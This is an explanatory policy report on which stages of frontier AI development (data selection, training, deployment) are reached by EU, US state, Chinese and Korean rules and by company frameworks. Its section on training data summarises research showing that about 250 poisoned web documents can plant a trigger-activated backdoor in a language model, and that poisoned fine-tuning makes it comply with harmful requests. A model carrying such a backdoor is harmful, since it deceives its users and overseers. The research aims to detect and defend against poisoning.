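# Which stages of frontier AI development do laws, standards and company safety frameworks reach?

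## What are the stages of development, and what does it take for a rule to reach one?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build such models, and each new one takes many months. Legislators usually define the category by the amount of computing used in training, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic), because a developer can count these long before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

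Since 2023, China, the European Union, South Korea and three American states have adopted laws that cover frontier AI models. The United States has no such federal statute, only a June 2026 executive order with a voluntary scheme for government testing, and some bills in Congress. Developers have also written company safety frameworks, which are their own policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. Most of these rules apply when a particular event occurs, very often a model's release. A great deal happens before release and more happens afterwards, so whether the law covers a model depends on the stage the model has reached.

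### The six stages

Data selection comes before any training. The developer chooses, filters and weights the material the model will learn from, such as web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives and text written by older models. These choices determine much of what the model can learn. A developer might leave out detailed papers on dangerous viruses, or decide how to treat copyrighted and personal material. Later training can teach a model to refuse questions on a subject, but removing knowledge from a finished model is much harder than leaving the material out of its training data.

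In pretraining, the model learns from that very large body of data, typically by predicting the next piece of text repeatedly for weeks or months. The developer decides the model's size, its internal design and how much computing power to use. The resulting model is capable, but it continues whatever text it is given and does not reliably behave like an assistant.

Post-training covers all training between pretraining and release. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever scores well. During post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds to dangerous requests, which tools it can use and how long it can work unsupervised. This stage adds skills as well as changing how the model behaves, which is one reason to count its computing along with that of pretraining.

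Internal deployment means making the model available only inside the organisation that developed it. Engineers write code with it, researchers run experiments with it, and automated systems may use it continuously. The organisation has to decide who can use the model, which files and machines it can access, how it is monitored, and whether the safeguards meant for customers also apply to staff.

External deployment begins when anyone outside the developer can use the model, from a few selected partners to the whole public. The decisions at this stage are who gets access, what filters apply, and whether users reach the model over the internet or download its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A restricted release is still external deployment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes how Anthropic restricted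 the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

The next stage is later updates, when the developer may retrain the model, relax its restrictions or connect it to new tools. A model that gains the ability to send email or run programs can do damage in new ways even if its weights have not changed.

The order is only a rough guide, because the stages overlap. Developers save copies of a model partway through training, and staff may use one while training continues, so internal deployment can start before post-training ends. A model can help prepare the data for its successor. Outside testers may have access weeks before launch, and developers may return a released model to post-training to update it.

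Laws define deployment differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a model so that it can use, change or copy the model or build it into other software. It excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation, so a testing firm can work with a model for a month without the developer having legally deployed it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, extends the exception to research. The EU's AI Act uses a different threshold, placing a model on the Union market, so a model that a company launches only in the United States has been deployed under Californian law but may still be outside the European rules.

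### Four questions and a scale

A rule reaches a stage of development only if something in that stage triggers a duty, so the word "development" in a statute proves little. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, in which a single incident of a listed kind causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That definition covers practically everything a company does with a model, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to do anything.

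How far a rule reaches into a stage of development depends on what event triggers the duty, what the developer must then do, who outside the company can check that it did so, and what sanction follows if it did not.

California's transparency report is a useful example. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, a developer must publish a report on its website covering such things as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Anyone can read the report, minus redactions for trade secrets and security, but the law creates no inspector who could test the model against it. The state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, though the penalty clause covers only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company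 that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

Duties also differ in weight, and a four-step scale helps to compare them:

| Step | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Follow its own policy |
| 2 | Document or report something |
| 3 | Meet a condition before going on |

Whether a duty is binding or voluntary does not determine its step. A company that voluntarily publishes and follows a safety framework is at step 1. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. This is still step 1, because the company decides most of the content and can change it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the duty is binding, and a breach can cost the company $1 million.

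The scale records the form of a duty, which can make a rule look more demanding than it is. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a condition before going on, so it counts as step 3, but the statement consists of names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and no official has to approve the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a more substantial condition. Companies that sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they find the systemic risk acceptable. (Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.) The company makes this finding itself, so the question about outside checks has to stay separate from the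 question about what a rule demands.

### The laws and their status in December 2026

The AI Act has the widest scope of the Western laws. As amended this summer, it applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can exempt a model above that threshold or designate one below it. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

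Nobody could enforce these rules for the first year. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. For evaluations, the European Commission's procedural rules allow it to appoint independent experts and to request access to a model through a programming interface or even to its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Members of the public, businesses that build on a model, and whistleblowers can all complain to the Office.

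The Office has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this remark new in connection with specific incidents. The power to examine source code is useful only if the Office has enough people to read it, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

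Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, and must still show compliance with those duties by other adequate means.

The EU's digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning applications in sensitive fields or inside regulated products. Those rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, finds that they rolled back nothing already in force. The duties on frontier models were already in force, and their enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

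All three American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Their main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same effective date. The Illinois duties to have a framework and to hire an independent auditor take effect a year later, on 1 January 2028.

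Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for any later one (previously $30 million). According to CSIS, drafts of both RAISE and California's SB 53 also required outside review, but legislators removed that requirement before the final text of each. Illinois kept its requirement for an annual audit. The auditor will check whether the developer met the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, but need not judge whether its models are safe. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers to the authorities. RAISE has no such provision, so New York will rely more on what companies choose to tell it.

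None of the three is fully settled. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but changing it would require new legislation.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, have no computing threshold. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, but not to research and development that never becomes a public service. Authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and can fine providers under China's wider laws on data and cybersecurity. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers AI businesses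 in general, but an implementing decree limits the Act's safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

| Framework | Status | Who must comply | Threshold | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Binding | Providers placing a model on the EU market | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
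| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Signatories | As in the Act | August 2025 | None of its own; the Act's fines stand behind it |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Above 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from start date | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Above 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
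| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from start date | As in California | Above 10^26 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | As in New York |
| China, Interim Measures | Binding | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | None | 15 August 2023 | Suspension of service; fines under other laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding | AI businesses serving the Korean market | 10^26 for the safety duties | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won |

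The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, one violation in California costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the same violation costs at most 0.005%, while the maximum European fine rises to $600 million. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and a lawsuit by a state does harm beyond the fine. Even so, a large company that considered only the fines would put compliance with European law first.

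### An example model

We use a hypothetical model to illustrate the dates. Its developer had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026, operates in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice. The developer does no business in China or South Korea, so we include their rules only for comparison.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Total operations so far |
|---|---|---|
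| 1 February | The developer fixes the training data | 0 |
| 1 March to 31 May | Pretraining | 8×10^25 |
| 1 to 30 June | Post-training | 1.1×10^26 |
| 1 July | Internal use begins | 1.1×10^26 |
| 15 September | Release, including in the EU | 1.1×10^26 |
| 1 December | An update adds new tools | 1.1×10^26, plus any further training |

The model crosses the two legal thresholds more than three months apart. If pretraining runs at a steady pace for its 92 days, it uses about 8.7×10^23 operations a day and passes the European threshold of 10^25 on 12 March. When pretraining ends, the total is still 2×10^25 operations short of the American threshold of 10^26. Post-training adds 10^24 operations a day, so the total reaches the American threshold on about 20 June, eleven days before staff start to use the model.

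The California and New York laws cover the developer even in the months before 20 June. Both define a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing to cross the threshold, and this developer planned for 1.1×10^26 from the start. The Illinois definition omits "intends to use" and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using the required computing, which leaves room to argue about whether it applies in those months. This could matter for a newcomer, but not for a company that has already trained a frontier model, since it is a frontier developer anyway.

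The model's status is determined slightly differently from its developer's. All three states define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and on a literal reading of that past tense, the example model does not qualify until late June. On that reading, if the developer had used 1.5×10^25 operations for post-training instead of 3×10^25, the total would have been only 9.5×10^25. The model would then be a systemic-risk model under EU law but not a frontier model under any of the three state laws, at least until an update added enough training to bring the total above 10^26.

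## Does any rule govern which data a model is trained on?

When the developer of the example model finalizes its training data on 1 February 2027, it has not yet run any training operations that would count toward the legal thresholds. But its choice of data will affect what the finished model knows and how easily an outsider could sabotage it. In 2025, two groups of researchers measured these effects by training language models from scratch on data they controlled.

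### What the choice of data can do

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if the developer removes dual-use material, which has both legitimate and harmful applications, from its training data. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then classified each flagged document by whether it belonged to the subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

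The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When the test didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about weapons-related biology, and their general knowledge did not measurably suffer. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. Those protections quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text.

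Filtering is much less useful once a model can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and note that the biology texts in their experiment came from a project that cost over $200,000. Their models were also small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of the ability to help build a weapon.

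The evidence that filtering prevents bad behaviour is weaker. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

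Later work suggests that filtering could suit larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that the larger the model, the more filtering reduced its performance in the unwanted subject. Frontier models are far larger, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. The effects of filtering also may not last. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which some dual-use capabilities of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, improved after researchers fine-tuned it on virus genomes that its developers had left out of its training data.

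A developer also can't tell how well a filter works without training a model on the filtered data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, calls these experiments expensive, error-prone and slow. A regulator would therefore find it hard to specify a good filter in advance.

Data selection also affects security, because most training data comes from websites that strangers can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied what happens when an attacker plants documents in that data. They tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The behaviour in this case was harmless, since the model only produced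 gibberish.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. In another, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, and the model then complied with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, so knowing where the data came from helps a great deal.

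### What the EU requires

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those of open-source models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that the template is mandatory, unlike the Code of Practice. The summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The Commission also mentions privacy, discrimination, scientific research and competition. It does not mention preventing catastrophic misuse, although it hopes researchers will use the summaries to study harms associated with the data.

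The summary covers all training, from pretraining to the last fine-tuning before release. Providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type, such as text or images. For material they collected from the web themselves, they must name their crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. They must also disclose whether they trained on users' data, and which AI models generated any synthetic data. For commercially licensed data, the template requires them to state only whether they used any and the type of content.

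Providers report the amount of text as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range would cover both the 550 billion tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment and a dataset 18 times as large. The think tank Open Future objects to these ranges in its response to the template, *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It had proposed that providers give precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

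The template contains very little about filtering for safety. Its section on removing illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, describes removal measures only as "advisable" where the data is likely to contain such content, and explicitly excludes "data selection practices". Most dual-use biology is legal to publish, so a provider that filtered it out would not have to report this as removing illegal content. A provider that uses only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to choosing that part, so its summary might include a sentence about the filter. Apart from that sentence, the summaries for the filtered and unfiltered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment could have been nearly identical.

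The provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market, when most of the training is over. The AI Office can check whether the provider has filled in the template properly, and can order corrections or impose the fines described earlier. It will not check whether the provider used a particular book or article.

The Act's copyright duty applies earlier in practice. EU law lets developers copy works that they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the copyright owner has opted out. Website owners often do this with robots.txt, a file with instructions for crawlers. Every provider must have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs, and it can only do so properly while collecting the data. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice also commit not to bypass paywalls and to keep their crawlers away from websites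 that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers.

Providers must describe their data in more depth in the technical documentation that the AI Office can request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include where the data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how the provider cleaned and filtered it. The Office could therefore find out whether a company had filtered out material on dangerous biology, but the public would not. The annex does not require providers to filter out any particular data.

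The Code's safety chapter comes closest to recommending this. It lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure, though signatories can choose others. The Code illustrates filtering with data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Dangerous scientific knowledge would have been a stronger example, because the experiments give better support for filtering it.

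### What developers have published in Europe

In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary in the required format, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. More summaries appeared around 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, counted 39 on 7 August. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including some from all three companies. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none that the researchers could find.

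The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. Its best marks have gone to small European projects, while the leading companies have done worse, particularly on usefulness:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
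| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades are the lab's own, not a regulator's findings, but the complaints behind them are serious. AIAL reported in August that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't identify the version, so nobody could tell which pages were in the training data. Some wrote that they "may use" a measure against illegal content, which leaves unclear whether they did. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

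In August the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some had not published the training-data form, and others had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores the request can expect a second one, and then a fine. Companies seem to have published something because they expect enforcement, but their summaries are not yet very informative.

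### California's disclosure law and the case against it

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites before making a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians. The law has no minimum company size or computing threshold, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information.

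One of the topics AB 2013 lists is whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why. On a natural reading, a company that removed virology papers to make its model safer would have to disclose this, so the law comes closer than the EU template to covering safety filtering. But it requires only a summary, for which a sentence might be enough, and a company that did no filtering could report that.

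In practice, the disclosures are very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems together and divides the data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups. An illustrator might learn from such a document that a company used public images, but not whether it used a particular drawing.

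AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. The state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which it can seek up to $2,500 per violation. That is tiny for a frontier developer, though a court could also order the company to comply.

xAI sued to block the law in late 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could tell competitors which data to collect. California replies that these are factual statements about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

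The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, but Lawfare points out that the court's reasoning could affect other AI transparency laws. SB 53 is an obvious candidate because it also makes companies publish information. Congress could also override AB 2013, as some federal proposals would do.

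The Knight Institute's brief in support of the law, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that people need this information to make sensible choices about AI products. Summaries this vague may not give it to them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Even a very good disclosure would not require a developer to change its training data.

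### China's sampling tests

China's Interim Measures require providers of public generative AI services to train models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set numerical tests for these general duties since November 2025.

The provider must assess each source before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider must check again after collection. Reviewers then examine a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass. The provider must also use automated tools, such as keyword searches, to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass.

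An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. The list begins with political content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or material that damages the country's image, and continues with terrorism, violence, pornography, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. It has no entry for scientific knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. An official might classify such knowledge as harm to national security, but the tests seem poorly designed to catch it. A training set could contain thousands of detailed papers on dangerous viruses and still pass, because they would be a tiny fraction of the total. For the same reason, a random sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

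The standard is formally a recommendation, but many providers must register with the internet regulator before offering a service to the public, and they submit a safety assessment based on the standard. For those companies, the tests are in effect a condition for launch.

Chinese providers remove political content with much the same techniques a safety team would use to remove dangerous biology. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse alignment methods, warns that data filtering allows the targeted suppression of information, and that anyone who filters or manipulates a public dataset can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a good reason to be careful about who decides what a filter removes. Secrecy about filtering is also harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell a safety measure from censorship if they don't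 know what the developer took out.

### Does any rule require developers to remove dangerous knowledge?

The table compares the rules on the four-step scale, where 1 means following one's own policy, 2 means documenting or reporting, and 3 means meeting a condition before continuing.

| Rule | Main purpose | When the developer must act | Must it leave data out? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Copyright and privacy | By release in the EU | No | 2 |
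| EU copyright policy | Copyright | During data collection | Yes, works whose owners opted out | 1 |
| EU technical documentation | Official oversight | By release in the EU | No | 2 |
| EU Code, safety chapter (voluntary) | Severe risk | Before and after release | No, filtering is optional | 1 |
| California AB 2013 | Public information | Before release in California | No | 2 |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Content control | During data collection and before launch | Yes, illegal and harmful content | 3 |

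Some rules therefore do govern data selection. A developer that ignored opt-outs in Europe could face a fine, and one that failed the sampling tests in China might be unable to launch. Most countries also criminalize possessing child sexual abuse images, whatever the purpose. But none of the AI laws and standards in the table requires a developer to remove material because it would give a model dangerous capabilities.

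The EU's rules on terrorist content cover some dangerous information, including instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances in order to commit an attack. But they concern the removal of posts from online platforms, and in the training-data template, providers only have to report what they did about illegal material. A scientific paper on how a virus spreads would not normally count as terrorist content.

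Some duties could lead to filtering indirectly. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a company might decide that filtering its training data is the best way to do so. If the AI Office thought a model was too dangerous, it could order the company to reduce the risk, but by then the model would probably be finished and the easiest time to filter would have passed. In California, a large developer could be fined under SB 53 for breaking a promise in its safety framework to filter its data, but the law doesn't require it to make that promise.

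For now, most decisions about dangerous data are up to the developer, and outsiders know little about them. When O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, several frontier companies had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but according to the paper, none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the results.

### What is due for the example model's data

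The example developer does not have to file anything about its data on 1 February 2027. It has signed the Code of Practice, so its crawlers should have respected opt-outs and avoided the excluded websites in the months before. It should also have kept records, because tracing the origins of trillions of tokens afterwards would be difficult.

The first disclosures are due seven and a half months later, when the model is released on 15 September. By then the developer must publish the EU summary on its website and alongside the model, and have the technical documentation ready for the AI Office. It must also post its AB 2013 disclosure before Californians can use the model. These documents must cover the data used in June's post-training as well as the data fixed in February. A newspaper that finds its domain in the summary will do so more than three months after pretraining ended.

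Suppose the developer considered removing detailed virology papers in January and decided against it. These data rules would not have stopped it from training on the papers, and it would not have to publish its reasons. If it had removed the papers, it would have to describe the filtering in its confidential EU documentation and probably mention it in the California disclosure.

The update on 1 December could require a new disclosure under California's AB 2013, which applies to any update that materially changes what a system can do. New tools could well qualify, even without further training. In that case, the developer must post the disclosure before releasing the updated system. The EU summary needs to change only if the developer has trained the model on additional data that affects what the summary should contain. If the change is materially significant, the revised summary is due with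 the updated model on 1 December. Otherwise, it can wait for the six-month update, due on 15 March 2028.

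## What binds a developer while a model is being trained?

The example developer starts pretraining on 1 March 2027. No law in force in Europe or the United States requires it to get a licence or any other approval to start or continue the run. A company may choose to delay training, and some bills in Congress would create federal registration and stop orders. Several duties do apply during training, and the most specific one is due before the run begins.

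### Notice to the European Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once the computation used to train its model passes 10^25 operations, or once it becomes known that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects companies to estimate the total before they start a large run, because they reserve computing power well in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the company must keep track of its actual and expected use, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold.

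The guidelines give two ways to make the estimate. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their theoretical speed and the share of that speed they achieve. By this method, pretraining the example model would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 92 days at half their theoretical speed. For many language models, the developer can instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach 8×10^25 operations after training on about 27 trillion tokens.

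The notice can be very short. It should give the estimate to two significant figures (1.1×10^26 for the example model) and describe how the developer calculated it. The developer doesn't have to attach a safety plan or wait for a reply.

A provider can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them, showing that the model will be well behind the most advanced ones. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider doesn't send a notice, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the provider.

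The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A more practical weakness is that the company supplies the computing figure itself. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate unreleased models, but the Commission would first need some reason to doubt the company's figure.

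### Assessing risk during the run

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pretraining run, not with the smaller experiments before it. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, so a provider can't start a new one by calling a fine-tuned version a new model. It is less clear how this applies to a model that never reaches the European market, but the example developer plans a European release in September.

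Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risk throughout that lifecycle. Under the guidelines, they are expected to take some measures continuously, and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions. Strictly, these duties begin when the model meets the legal test. The example model does so around 12 March, when it passes 10^25 operations. A developer that did nothing until then would have little time to prepare, and the guidelines are clearly written on the assumption that it will have started earlier.

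The Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points early on and complete a full assessment before they put the model on the market. During training, the example developer might, for instance, test a saved copy of the model every few weeks and again when pretraining ends.

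The Code's commitment to proceed only if the risk is acceptable covers development as well as release. Of all these rules, it comes closest to requiring a developer to stop training, though the company itself decides whether to stop. Tests are also less reliable during training, because a partly trained model may fail at tasks it could do easily after post-training.

The AI Office encourages providers to stay in informal contact while they train their models, but this contact does not give the Office a veto. It could help a cautious company learn of an objection before spending most of its budget.

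### American and South Korean duties during training

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the European notice, but starting a run can still change a company's legal position, because the law counts the computing a developer plans to use as well as what it has already used. A newcomer with enough revenue to count as a large developer would therefore need a published safety framework in March, months before its model reached the threshold. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has compared these laws, any frontier developer, large or small, must tell employees who work on risk about their whistleblower protections. A worried engineer could therefore report a dangerous training run to the state Attorney General, who might not otherwise know about it.

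The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois look more like permits. New York's rule applies to developing a frontier model in the state as well as operating one. METR describes the Illinois rule as a ban on operating a frontier model there without a statement, which developers must renew every year and pay a fee for. It is unclear whether training counts as operating. A company that trains in another state could probably start without either statement, though it would need them before operating the model in New York or Illinois. At $1,000 a day, the penalty for a missing statement would total $92,000 over the example model's pretraining. That is trivial compared with the cost of 20,000 chips, so the statement is useful mainly for showing officials whom to contact.

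South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies with very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Though these duties sound broader than anything in the American laws, on a literal reading the 10^26 threshold means they begin only when most of the training is over. For the example developer, they would begin around 20 June if it served the Korean market. The ministry can order a company to correct a failure, and can fine it only if it ignores the order.

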